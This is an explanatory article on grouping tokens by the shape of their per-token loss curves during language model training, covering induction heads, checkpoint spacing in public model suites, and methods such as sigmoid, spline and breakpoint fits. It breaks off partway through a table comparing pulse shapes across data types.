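# Clustering tokens by the shape of their loss curves during language model training

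## What a per-token loss curve shows and why tokens are grouped by it

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. During training, its average error falls along a smooth curve, but its error on a single token may hold steady for thousands of steps and then drop sharply, or fall and then rise again. Clustering tokens by their loss curves means recording these individual histories, grouping similar ones, and looking for what the tokens in each group have in common. They may all depend on a mechanism that formed inside the model just as its predictions of them improved, or they may just be about equally common or equally hard to guess.

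### From one prediction to a loss curve

Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the token that actually came next would have received more of that probability. The *per-token loss* scores one such prediction:

$$\ell_i = -\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token that comes next and $x_{<i}$ is all the text before it. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.25, the loss is 2 bits (base-2 logarithm) or 1.39 nats (natural logarithm). Each halving of the probability adds one bit. A token given a probability of 1 has zero loss, and a model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 15.6 bits on every token. Many papers call this loss *surprisal*.

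Loss is measured for a *token in context*, meaning one occurrence of a token together with the text before it. The vocabulary item "bank" has a single frequency in the training data, but each occurrence has its own loss.

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model's weights saved at one step of training. A token's *loss curve* is the series of losses on that token when each checkpoint processes the same passage. Averaging the loss over all tokens at each checkpoint gives the *aggregate loss*, the one curve developers normally watch.

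Averaging can hide a great deal. Take three tokens whose losses all start at 9 bits and end at 3, where each token does all of its improving over two checkpoint intervals and otherwise sits still:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Token B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Token C | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Average | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

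The average falls by exactly one bit per checkpoint, so it doesn't show that there were three separate drops. The timing in this example is contrived, but with a million tokens timing hardly matters, because a 6-bit drop in one token lowers the average by only six millionths of a bit. The average drops noticeably only when many tokens drop at once.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, produced the same effect by training a network on 500 small puzzles, some far more frequent than others. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each puzzle, while the overall loss fell smoothly.

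In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give evidence that real text behaves in much the same way. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and fitted an S-shaped step to each token's curve. Then they replaced each token's step with one average step, shifted to that token's *learning time*, the midpoint of its main drop. This barely changed the rate at which the aggregate loss fell, so the shape of the aggregate curve depends mostly on how many tokens drop at each point in training. They also trained a small transformer on arithmetic expressions with difficulty spread evenly over ten levels, and the aggregate loss fell almost linearly, like the straight line in the table. In ordinary text, the curve bends because the model learns many tokens early and progressively fewer later.

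Treating each token's loss as falling in a single step is still a simplification. When Michaud and colleagues compared language models of increasing size, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes, and a single clean drop was less common.

### Four shapes

Invented examples help to show what the curves look like. The numbers in them are only plausible guesses.

The *sudden drop* is the shape that attracts the most interest. Suppose an article introduces a fictional councillor called Quillhaven, which the tokenizer splits into "Quill" and "haven". At the second mention of the name, the loss on "haven" might stay near 12 bits early in training and then fall to 1 bit within a few checkpoints. A *breakthrough* is a short stretch of training in which a loss falls much faster than it does before and after.

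On a *plateau*, a token's loss barely changes. For example, the model soon learns that the last character of a telephone number in an advertisement is a digit, and the loss settles at about 3.3 bits, which corresponds to a one-in-ten guess. Further training cannot lower it because nothing in the text reveals which digit it is. The "of" in "in front of the house" also has a flat curve after the first checkpoints, but its loss is near zero. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) examined the tokens with flat curves in their own models and found mostly prepositions, determiners and punctuation.

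A *non-monotonic rise* is an increase in loss that later reverses. The comma in "Manchester United, who had lost twice" could show one. A model that has learned only how common each token is might give a comma a 5 percent probability in any position, for a loss of 4.3 bits. Once it learns that "States" tends to follow "United", it gives the comma less probability and the loss climbs, perhaps to 8 bits. The loss falls again when the model learns to take "Manchester" into account. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) selected 269 tokens that combined a very low final loss with unusually large rises during training, and 92 percent of them had a sudden rise of more than 2.5 bits that later reversed.

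*Forgetting* is a lasting rise after an earlier fall. The word suggests damage, and that can mislead. Take a typing error, "she thanked the the driver", and look at the second "the". In the runs of Chang and colleagues, 99.8 percent of the tokens that the models generated after 100 steps were "the", a comma or a full stop, so at that stage a doubled "the" costs very little. A better model puts almost no probability on it. The loss on this token goes up and stays up because the model now matches English more closely. (Some authors use "forgetting" for temporary rises as well, so it pays to check the definition.)

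How common each shape is depends on the stage of training measured. *Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) trained a pretrained model on a further 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text and tracked the loss on about 320,000 tokens in context. The loss fell notably for 26 percent of them, stayed low for 51 percent, stayed high for 11 percent and rose for 12 percent. If the model had started from random weights, nearly all of that 51 percent would have shown a drop, because it would have predicted almost nothing well at first.

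### Mechanisms and n-grams

A *mechanism* is a set of components in the model that carry out an identifiable computation. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, these components include attention heads, each of which moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The best-studied mechanism made of attention heads completes the pattern [A][B] ... [A] with [B], whatever A and B are. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works, and we can trace the steps using the councillor's name.

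At the first mention, an attention head in an early layer copies the identity of "Quill" into the position of "haven", which then holds a record of the token before it. Many sentences later, "Quill" appears again. A head in a later layer, the *induction head*, attends to the first "haven" because the record there matches the current token, and raises the probability that "haven" comes next. The later head depends on the earlier head's output, so this circuit appears in models with two layers of attention but not in models with one. To identify an induction head, Olsson and colleagues feed the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeat it. During the repeat, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one in the first pass and raise that token's probability.

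Induction heads form early in training, and quickly enough to leave a small dent in the aggregate loss curve, known as the *induction bump*.

An *n-gram probability* is a much cruder way to predict. It is the probability of a token given only the n−1 tokens before it, based on counts in the training data. If "United" occurs 1,000 times and "States" follows it 700 times, the bigram (n = 2) probability of "States" after "United" is 0.7. For n = 1 there is no context, so the probability is the token's frequency. These counts can't help predict a name that never appeared in the training data, but an induction head can easily predict it when it recurs in a passage.

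### What it may mean that tokens improve together

Before a language model has formed a mechanism, it predicts badly on every token that requires it. The mechanism then forms in a short window, during which the losses on all those tokens fall. So if the losses on a set of tokens fell together, one newly formed mechanism may explain all the drops. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) state in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that synchronised changes in loss imply that the examples rely on the same breakthrough.

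Clustering tokens by their loss curves requires only text and a set of checkpoints, so nobody has to label the data or choose a behaviour to measure in advance. Olsson and colleagues, by contrast, tracked the rise of in-context learning with a score designed for it, the loss at the 500th token of a passage minus the loss at the 50th. That score works well for someone who already suspects that models learn to exploit long contexts, but it can't reveal other behaviours that nobody thought to measure. Most transitions are also too small to show up in the aggregate loss, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals. When Kangaslahti and colleagues clustered loss curves from a model learning to add three-digit numbers, the clusters recovered the digit positions of the answer but missed the skill of carrying a digit.

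There is decent evidence that the sudden changes reflect something in the model rather than chance. Chang and colleagues trained five models from different random starting weights on differently shuffled data. In the median case, a token's curve in a second run matched its curve in the first more closely than 99.93 percent of other tokens' curves did. Each run saw different examples at any given step, so the examples just seen cannot explain a drop that recurs at the same point. Chang and colleagues conclude that some learning becomes possible only once the model has reached a particular state.

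That argument, however, applies to one token at a time. It does not establish that two tokens with matching curves depend on the same mechanism. Even if a shared mechanism produces shared timing, inferring the mechanism from the timing is logically weak. Two unrelated mechanisms can form in the same window, and Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that this would wrongly merge the tokens that depend on them into one cluster. A sharp drop in loss also does not guarantee a sharp change inside the model. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which many heads gradually became induction-like and the abrupt change came from their sum. A model can even reach the same loss on the same token in different ways at different times, using frequency early on and something subtler later.

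The main alternative to shared mechanisms is that the model learns frequent tokens sooner because it gets more practice on them. Two tokens of similar frequency and difficulty should then improve at similar times, even if the model handles them in unrelated ways. This would also account for the close match between runs, since a token's frequency is roughly the same in every shuffle of the data. Wang and colleagues found that average learning time rises as tokens get rarer and as the amount of context needed to predict them grows. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 checkpoints and found that frequency, n-gram probability and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context account for up to 98 percent of the variance in the probabilities that models give to words.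 That figure describes predictions at a given checkpoint, so it doesn't establish how much of a curve's shape the same three quantities would explain, but they are the first explanation to suspect for a neat cluster.

The two explanations lead to different predictions in some cases. If a token's own statistics set its learning time, the loss on "haven" in the councillor's name should fall late, because the pair "Quill", "haven" is rare or absent in the training data. If a shared mechanism sets it, that loss should fall as soon as induction heads exist, along with the loss on every other repeated name and phrase, common or rare. A cluster that includes tokens from both common and rare phrases is therefore much stronger evidence for a shared mechanism than one whose members are all equally common. Researchers usually check for this with regressions on frequency.

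In other cases the explanations overlap, because predicting from n-gram statistics is itself a computation that part of the model must perform. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched for the smallest part of a model that still makes bigram predictions when everything else is set to zero. This subnetwork had roughly 10 million parameters regardless of model size, with the largest share in the first layer, and removing it badly damaged the full model's predictions. It is a mechanism by any ordinary standard, and the model may well use it to predict all the tokens in a cluster that became predictable from the preceding token alone.

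The statistics of the training text can also determine when a mechanism forms. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that induction heads require training text in which pairs of tokens recur, and measures how often a token repeats within a passage and how reliably the same continuation follows. Michaud and colleagues propose that models acquire discrete modules in order of how often each is useful. In this theory, the modules are real even though frequency determines when they form. The relevant frequency is how often the module is used, which can be high even where the token is rare.

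Researchers often still disagree about how finely to divide mechanisms. Suppose the losses on "don" after "Wimble" and on "thesis" after "photosyn" fall together. Both predictions may use the same bigram mechanism, or the model may have stored two separate facts that happened to appear equally often in the training data. The curves look identical either way. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to disable a component of the model (an *ablation*) and check whether both predictions fail while those on equally common tokens outside the cluster still work.

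## Collecting the loss curves: tokens, checkpoints and training runs

The input to clustering is a table of losses for each training run. Each row is one token in context, each column is one checkpoint, and each entry is the token's loss in bits at that checkpoint, so a row gives one loss curve. Every run's table covers the same tokens in the same contexts.

### Choosing the tokens

The passages should come from held-out text, which the model never trained on. Otherwise a token's loss may fall just because the model has memorised the passage. Chang and colleagues cut a web corpus into sequences of 128 tokens, trained on 80 percent of them and drew their test tokens from the rest. The training portion contained 5.1 billion tokens and each run processed 33 billion, so each run went through the training portion about six times.

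Researchers who use a public model didn't choose its training data, so they have to search it for overlaps with their evaluation text. Michaelov and colleagues collected sentences from a separate web corpus and removed any that also appeared in their models' training corpora.

Chang and colleagues sampled ten tokens from each of 100,000 held-out sequences, for a million rows in total. Taking only ten per sequence makes the sample more varied. A million tokens taken from whole sequences would come from fewer than 8,000 passages, and neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their context, so a cluster might just contain tokens from one strange document. Keeping fewer tokens doesn't save computing time, because a single pass through the model produces a loss at all 128 positions. Michaelov and colleagues kept only one word per sentence.

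If tokens are sampled at random, many of the loss curves will be for commas and "the", because these are common in text. A researcher interested in repeated names may want to add extra examples of them. The sequences also need to be long enough to include the earlier mention of a name. In a 128-token sequence, an induction head can't use a first mention that came 200 tokens earlier.

Every checkpoint has to process identical sequences, with the same tokenizer and the same starting points. Dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training, should also be off because it would add noise to every curve.

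A million tokens, 222 checkpoints and 5 runs give 1.11 billion losses, which take up 4.4 gigabytes at four bytes each, or 2.2 gigabytes at two. The checkpoints take up much more space. One copy of a 124-million-parameter model, the size Chang and colleagues used, is about half a gigabyte, so 1,110 copies take about 550 gigabytes. If the checkpoints will be deleted afterwards, any other measurements have to be chosen and recorded first, because saving all 50,000 probabilities behind every loss would take about 220 terabytes.

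Computing the losses also takes little processor time compared with training. Chang and colleagues put training the five models at about 2,100 hours on one graphics processor, and the whole project, including the losses, at about 2,220.

### When to save checkpoints

Losses change fastest early in training, so evenly spaced checkpoints are too sparse at the start or needlessly dense at the end. Chang and colleagues let the gap between checkpoints grow in a straight line with the training step $t$:

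$$s(t) = s_0 + \frac{s_1 - s_0}{t_1}\,t$$

They set the first gap $s_0$ to 100 steps and the last gap $s_1$ to 25,000, over a run of $t_1$ = 1,000,000 steps. The number of checkpoints saved by step $t$ is the integral of $1/s(t)$. Solving for $t$ gives the step at which to save checkpoint $n$:

$$t_n = \frac{s_0 t_1}{s_1 - s_0}\left(e^{\,n(s_1-s_0)/t_1} - 1\right) \approx 4016\left(e^{\,0.0249\,n} - 1\right)$$

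The first three checkpoints are at steps 0, 101 and 205, and the last is at step 981,536. Eight come between step 0 and step 1,000, 42 between 1,000 and 10,000, 80 between 10,000 and 100,000, and 91 after that. Once training is well under way, each gap between checkpoints is roughly 2.5 percent of the steps completed so far. A drop in loss from step 50,000 to 55,000 therefore spans about four checkpoints, as does one from step 500,000 to 550,000.

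Most researchers can't afford to train their own models, so they use public checkpoints. The most widely used come from *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a set of models with up to 12 billion parameters. It includes checkpoints of each model at step 0, at every power of two up to step 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000.

| | Chang and colleagues | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
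| Tokens per step | 32,768 | 2,097,152 |
| Tokens in a full run | 33 billion | 300 billion |
| Checkpoints | 222 | 154 |
| Smallest gap | about 100 steps (3.3 million tokens) | 1 step (2.1 million tokens) |
| Largest gap | nearly 25,000 steps (0.8 billion tokens) | 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens) |
| Checkpoints between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens | 27 | 1 |

The last row covers the period in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in their models. In Pythia, this period runs from step 1,192 to step 2,384 and includes only one public checkpoint, at step 2,000. The checkpoints just before and after the period are at steps 1,000 and 3,000, or 2.1 and 6.3 billion tokens.

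The right window for Pythia may differ somewhat, because token counts don't transfer neatly between training set-ups. Michaelov and colleagues found that models trained on half a million tokens per step generally reached the same phases in fewer steps than Pythia, even though Pythia sees four times as many tokens per step. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) places the formation of induction heads near step 1,000 and cites work that found several mechanisms emerging in Pythia between 2 and 10 billion tokens. Even that wider window contains only four checkpoints.

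With so few checkpoints, very different histories can look identical. Here are four invented tokens whose losses (in bits) agree at steps 1,000 and 2,000:

| Step | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early drop | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Late drop | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Gradual fall | 9 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Rise, then drop | 9 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 3 |

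From the public checkpoints, all four curves look like a plateau at 9, a straight slope and a plateau at 3. The slope doesn't show whether the drop was sudden or when it happened, and the temporary rise doesn't appear at all. If the curves also agree elsewhere, any clustering algorithm will group the four tokens together, and their losses will seem to fall at the same time only because of the checkpoint schedule.

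Noise makes this worse. *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*, which logged the losses of individual tokens while training OLMo-2 models, reports that these curves are often noisy. A single low reading could be a real change or a fluctuation, and distinguishing the two requires several neighbouring checkpoints.

Researchers often use only some of the public checkpoints to save computing time, and it matters which ones they skip. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 Pythia checkpoints and goes straight from step 1,000 to step 3,000, so it has none between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses 32, including all 20 that exist before step 10,000, and skips only later ones. The second selection is clearly better for studying early drops in loss.

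A researcher who needs even more closely spaced checkpoints can rerun the early part of a small model's training and save the model more often. Three thousand steps are about 2 percent of a Pythia run, and Biderman and colleagues supply code that reproduces the original batches in order. The learning rate (the size of each weight update) should still follow the schedule for the full 143,000 steps, because a shortened schedule would change the training being studied.

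### Why one run is not enough

A curve from one run mixes what is typical of the token with accidents of that run, some of them large. Van der Wal and colleagues found two runs with unusual final accuracy among 50 Pythia runs, and the same two had loss spikes, which are abrupt jumps in the aggregate loss. A spike can raise the loss on thousands of unrelated tokens at once, and a clustering algorithm would group them together. Single checkpoints can also be odd. Michaelov and colleagues traced an irregularity in their results for a GPT-2 model to one checkpoint of one run. Plotting the average loss across tokens at each checkpoint of each run before clustering will catch most of these problems.

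To test whether curves recur across their five runs, Chang and colleagues smoothed each curve and measured the Euclidean distance between pairs, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to 99.93 percent of other tokens' curves. With a million tokens, about 700 other tokens' curves were still closer. Results were similar without smoothing.

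This figure is impressive, but it doesn't isolate timing, because Euclidean distance also depends on how high the curves are. A token that ends at 0.5 bits will be far from one that ends at 9 bits no matter when their losses dropped. Other results in the paper suggest that height is more consistent between runs than timing. The correlation between runs was 0.98 for final loss and 0.84 for the point at which a token was learned. A stricter test would compare each token only with others that start and end at similar losses.

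Wang and colleagues also report that the same token's loss falls at similar times in three runs with different random seeds. They show this with selected examples and give no overall figure to compare with the 99.93 percent.

A pattern that recurs across runs can't be explained by one run's data order or starting weights, but it could come from the architecture, tokenizer or learning-rate schedule that the runs share. In all five of Chang and colleagues' models, the learning rate rose for the first 10,000 steps and then declined. If many losses fell near step 10,000 in every run, the change in learning rate would be an obvious possible cause.

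Most importantly, the runs use the same text, so their curves could match because of token frequency, n-gram probability, context length or anything else fixed by the corpus or the passage. Reproducible curves are therefore a precondition for finding shared mechanisms, but they aren't evidence for them. Chang and colleagues used regressions to measure how much these fixed properties explain.

Models with different internals can also make similar predictions. Michaelov and colleagues trained transformers alongside Mamba and RWKV models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention heads. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities that any two of these models assigned to the test words correlated at 0.93 or higher.

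It is best to keep the runs separate until after clustering, because averaging their loss curves can make sudden learning look gradual. Suppose a token's loss drops by 6 bits at a single checkpoint in all five runs, but one checkpoint later in each successive run. The average curve falls by 1.2 bits at five checkpoints in a row, although the loss did not fall gradually in any run.

### Public checkpoints and curves

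The PolyPythias are the obvious choice for checking whether clusters recur across training runs. Van der Wal and colleagues added nine runs to the existing one at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with the usual 154 checkpoints per run. They also published the training data for each run in the order the model saw it, so a researcher can count how often a token or n-gram had occurred by any checkpoint. The smallest models need little enough compute to evaluate at every checkpoint. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads handle ambiguous words, covers all 154 checkpoints of the 14-million-parameter model but only 20 of the 410-million-parameter one. Michaelov and colleagues recommend running Pythia models in 32-bit arithmetic because of a known problem with the 16-bit format used in training.

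The PolyPythias have the same wide gaps between checkpoints as the original suite, which is a serious drawback for studying induction heads. An older set of ten GPT-2 runs, which Karamcheti and colleagues released in 2021, may be more suitable. According to van der Wal and colleagues, the set covers two model sizes and has 600 checkpoints per run. Each run lasted 400,000 steps at about half a million tokens per step. Even if the checkpoints were evenly spaced, about seven would fall between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Michaelov and colleagues left out one of the larger models because of a known fault.

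Michaelov and colleagues trained the Parc models to compare architectures. There are six runs each of a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model, with 73 checkpoints per run. Runs with the same seed saw the same text at the same steps. All of them use Pythia's tokenizer, so a researcher can run identical rows through Parc and Pythia models and see how a token's curve changes with the training corpus, although model size and batch size also differ. Michaelov, in *Parc-Pythia (Seed 0)*, gives the length of the runs as only 4,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens, short of the 2.5-billion mark. A researcher who wants to use them to study induction heads would be wise to run the repeated-random-token test on the final checkpoints first.

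Ai2, a non-profit research institute, has released more recent models. Its *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints* describes a set made for research on early training, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps. These checkpoints are no closer together in steps than Pythia's, but researchers can use them to check results on a newer model.

Finally, a researcher can start without running a model. In June 2026 Wang and colleagues released their curve-fitting code and the losses of a million tokens in context across the checkpoints of their experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The training corpus mixed English and Chinese text with mathematics and code, so the data are well suited to comparing clustering methods and checking whether clusters follow subject matter. The Pythia and Parc checkpoints are more useful for testing whether the tokens in a cluster depend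 on the same attention heads, because that requires an ablation, which needs the model's weights and not just its losses.

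## Describing the shape of a single curve

A row of the loss table can hold more than 200 noisy numbers. Before comparing rows, researchers usually reduce each one to a few quantities, such as when the loss fell, how far it fell and whether it rose again. There are four published ways of doing this, and they can give conflicting accounts of the same token. Here is an invented curve that falls, rises and falls again:

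| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
| Loss (bits) | 12 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 2 |

Each checkpoint comes at twice the training step of the previous one, so the checkpoints are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The loss falls by 8 bits up to checkpoint 4, rises by 6 bits at checkpoint 5, and then falls by another 8 bits.

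### Fitting one S-shaped step

The S-shaped step that Wang and colleagues fit to each token's curve is a *sigmoid*:

$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\left[1-\sigma(\lambda_i(t-\tau_i))\right], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $t$ is the training step, $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$ is the plateau after the drop, $\Delta_i$ is the size of the drop and $\tau_i$ is the learning time. The sharpness $\lambda_i$ sets how long the drop lasts, and the middle 80 percent of it takes about $4.4/\lambda_i$ steps. Wang and colleagues use this formula to extract the main change from a noisy curve, and they don't claim that losses follow it exactly. They also let $\Delta_i$ be negative. The curve then rises and $\tau_i$ marks the middle of the rise, so anyone using these learning times should check the sign of $\Delta_i$ first.

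On the invented curve, with checkpoint number as the horizontal axis, two sigmoids tie for the smallest squared error. One drops from 12 bits to 5.5 just after checkpoint 2, and the other drops from 8.5 to 2 just before checkpoint 7. The learning time is therefore either about 2,000 steps or about 64,000. The late sigmoid would fit better if the loss at checkpoint 5 were a tenth of a bit higher, and the early one would if it were a tenth lower. Noise alone could therefore make the token appear to be learned early in one run and late in the next.

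Neither fit captures the rise, and both estimate the drop at 6.5 bits when each real drop was 8. The sharpness $\lambda_i$ is uninformative here because both fits are nearly vertical, so it increases to the software's upper limit. The only useful warning of a poor fit is that each leaves about half of the variance unexplained.

### Smoothing the whole curve

In earlier work, two members of the five-run study's team fitted sigmoids to the average curve of each vocabulary item. The curves for single tokens in context often have both peaks and dips, so Chang and colleagues instead fitted a *spline*, a smoothed chain of 25 straight segments, to the loss against the logarithm of the training step. They took two measurements from the fitted curve $s(t)$.

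The *age of acquisition* is the first point at which the curve gets halfway from chance to its own minimum:

$$t_{\text{AoA}} = \min\left\{t : s(t) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log_2 V + s_{\min}\right)\right\}$$

$V$ is the size of the vocabulary. For 50,000 entries, the chance level $\log_2 V$ is 15.6 bits. *Forgettability* is the total of all the rises along the curve:

$$F = \sum_j \max\left(0,\; s(t_{j+1}) - s(t_j)\right)$$

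Eight points can't determine 25 segments, so we can use the straight lines between the points as $s(t)$. The minimum is 2 bits, which puts the halfway mark at 8.8. The curve first crosses this mark at about step 2,600. By checkpoint 5 the loss is back up at 10 bits, and it falls below 8.8 for good only at about step 33,000, but the age of acquisition doesn't reflect this later rise and fall. Forgettability is 6 bits, which correctly measures the size of the rise but not when it happened. Six separate rises of 1 bit would give the same total.

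A worse problem is that tokens the model never learns can appear to be learned early. If a token's loss starts at 15.6 bits and only falls to 15, the halfway mark is 15.3, and the first small dip crosses it. Chang and colleagues examined 122 tokens that combined very low 5-gram probabilities with very early ages of acquisition. For 96 percent of them, the loss never improved on chance by more than 5 percent. These tokens could easily fill a cluster of "early" tokens, so it makes sense to remove tokens whose loss improves little overall before analyzing timing.

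Some of these measurements also reproduce better than others. Between runs, age of acquisition correlated at 0.84 and forgettability at 0.79. The standard deviation of the loss over the last quarter of training, which Chang and colleagues use to measure late fluctuation, correlated at only 0.65.

### Fitting a straight line

Lin and colleagues use the crudest of the four methods. They number the checkpoints from 0 to $n$, fit a straight line $ax+b$ to the losses by least squares, and take the difference between its two ends:

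$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = (an+b) - b = an$$

A threshold of 0.2 on this difference separates falling and rising tokens from flat ones. Flat tokens are then divided by whether their final loss is above or below the average loss of all tokens at the last checkpoint. The shares come from the paper's run of continued training on mathematical text.

| Class | Rule | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| High to low (H→L) | $\Delta\mathcal{L} < -0.2$ | 26% |
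| Low to high (L→H) | $\Delta\mathcal{L} > 0.2$ | 12% |
| Low to low (L→L) | change within ±0.2, final loss at or below average | 51% |
| High to high (H→H) | change within ±0.2, final loss above average | 11% |

The class names can be misleading. A token whose line rises from 9 to 9.3 counts as "low to high", although its loss was never low. "Flat" refers only to the line, and Lin and colleagues found that the losses of many tokens in the two flat classes fluctuated strongly. Many of the most erratic tokens were in messy text such as timetables, bibliographic references and strings of custom symbols, but some were ordinary conjunctions, word endings and punctuation marks.

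The line fitted to the invented curve falls from 10.8 bits to 3.2, so the token goes into the high-to-low class. This describes the start and end fairly but omits the two drops and the rise between them. The class also depends on which checkpoints are included in the fit. A line fitted only to checkpoints 3 to 7 rises by 0.4 bits, which puts the token in the low-to-high class even though its loss starts at 5 bits and ends at 3 over that range.

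The method takes little enough compute to run on billions of tokens, uses every checkpoint, and is barely affected by a single odd reading in the middle of the curve. But it discards all information about timing, so it can't help find tokens that improved at the same time. Lin and colleagues used the classes only as motivation. Their training method selects tokens by comparing each token's current loss with its loss under a reference model trained on high-quality text.

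### Finding the sharpest bend

The last method looks for one point on the curve. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, define a breakpoint as the step where the slope increases most:

$$t_{\text{break}} = \arg\max_t \; \left\{f(t+\Delta) - 2f(t) + f(t-\Delta)\right\}$$

The expression in braces is the change in $f$ just after $t$ minus the change just before it. The researcher chooses the gap $\Delta$, which is unrelated to the drop size $\Delta_i$ in the sigmoid. If there is no checkpoint at the required distance, Chen and colleagues estimate the value from neighbouring checkpoints.

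"Sudden Drops in the Loss" uses the formula to put events in order during the training of BERT models, which fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. It measures how well attention heads pick out grammatically related words and how often the model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Both scores rose abruptly, the first before the second, during a steep fall in aggregate loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Order alone doesn't establish a cause, so the study also included models trained with a penalty that suppressed the grammatical attention pattern. These models failed to develop the more complex grammatical abilities.

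A formula that finds the largest increase in slope marks the start of an improvement on a rising score, but the end of one on a falling loss. For example, if the loss readings are 9, 9, 9, 3, 3, 3, the slope increases most at the fourth reading, where the drop is over. Kangaslahti and colleagues apply the formula to the losses of single examples and describe the result as the start of a breakthrough, but the formula as printed finds the end. The largest decrease in slope would mark the start.

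With a gap of one checkpoint, the changes in slope at checkpoints 2 to 7 of the invented curve are −5, +5, +7, −7, −5 and +5. The formula therefore picks checkpoint 4, the bottom of the dip. Reversing the sign picks checkpoint 5, the top of the rise. Neither version finds the start of the first drop or measures the size of any drop or rise.

This method is also the most sensitive to noise. It combines three readings, counting the middle one twice, so independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits in each reading gives the result a standard deviation of 1.2 bits. Over 200 checkpoints, the largest bend caused by noise alone would typically be about 3 bits, which is enough to hide a moderate drop. Spacing the readings further apart helps, because the real change between them grows while the noise stays the same, but it also makes the timing less precise.

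| Method | Result for the invented curve | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | a 6.5-bit drop near step 2,000 or near step 64,000 | the rise and one of the drops |
| Spline | acquired at step 2,600; 6 bits of forgetting | the return above the halfway mark; the time of the rise |
| Straight line | falls by 7.7 bits, class H→L | all timing; the rise |
| Breakpoint | step 8,000 | every size; the start of either drop |

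A researcher could combine them, for instance by taking learning times from the sigmoid only where forgettability is low. The fitted spline contains much more information than the two numbers Chang and colleagues take from it, and it is the better input for clustering when the curves change direction several times.

### The case for a shared shape

This complexity would be unnecessary if all tokens' losses dropped in much the same way and differed only in timing. Wang and colleagues make roughly this claim about real text and support it with more than 110 training runs.

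Their argument starts from the speed at which a token's loss falls. Differentiating the sigmoid gives a symmetrical hump centred on the learning time, which they call a *learning pulse*:

$$-\frac{d\ell_i}{dt} \approx \frac{\Delta_i\lambda_i}{4}\,\operatorname{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\lambda_i(t-\tau_i)}{2}\right)$$

The area under the hump is $\Delta_i$. Sliding every token's pulse along the axis until its centre is at zero, and then averaging, gives a typical pulse $g$. The learning times themselves form a distribution $p(\tau)$, the *learning-time spectrum*. If all tokens share the pulse $g$, the speed at which the aggregate loss $L$ falls should be a sum of copies of $g$, one at each learning time:

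$$-\frac{dL}{dt} \approx \int p(\tau)\,g(t-\tau)\,d\tau$$

In the main experiment, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues divided the tokens into 40 groups by learning time. The groups' average pulses had very similar shapes. The spectrum had a long tail that roughly followed a power law. The formula closely reproduced the measured speed of improvement, so the single average step could replace all the individual ones.

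For the other runs, the horizontal axis is the amount of training data or the model size instead of training time. Fifty of these runs trained a 290-million-parameter model on 1 to 35 billion tokens, and sixty trained models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. A token's "learning time" is then the amount of data or the model size at which its loss drops. The same decomposition worked on both axes.

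To check whether the subject of the text matters, Wang and colleagues compared the average pulse in each of seven kinds of data with the overall average. They used cosine similarity, which ignores height and equals 1 when two curves are proportional.

| Data | Median drop | Median sharpness | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web | 0.815 | 0.323 | 1.000 |
| Mathematics | 0.803 | 0.324 | 0.999 |
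| English knowledge | 0.792 | 0.264 | 1.000 |
| Chinese knowledge | 0.829 | 0.313 | 1.000 |
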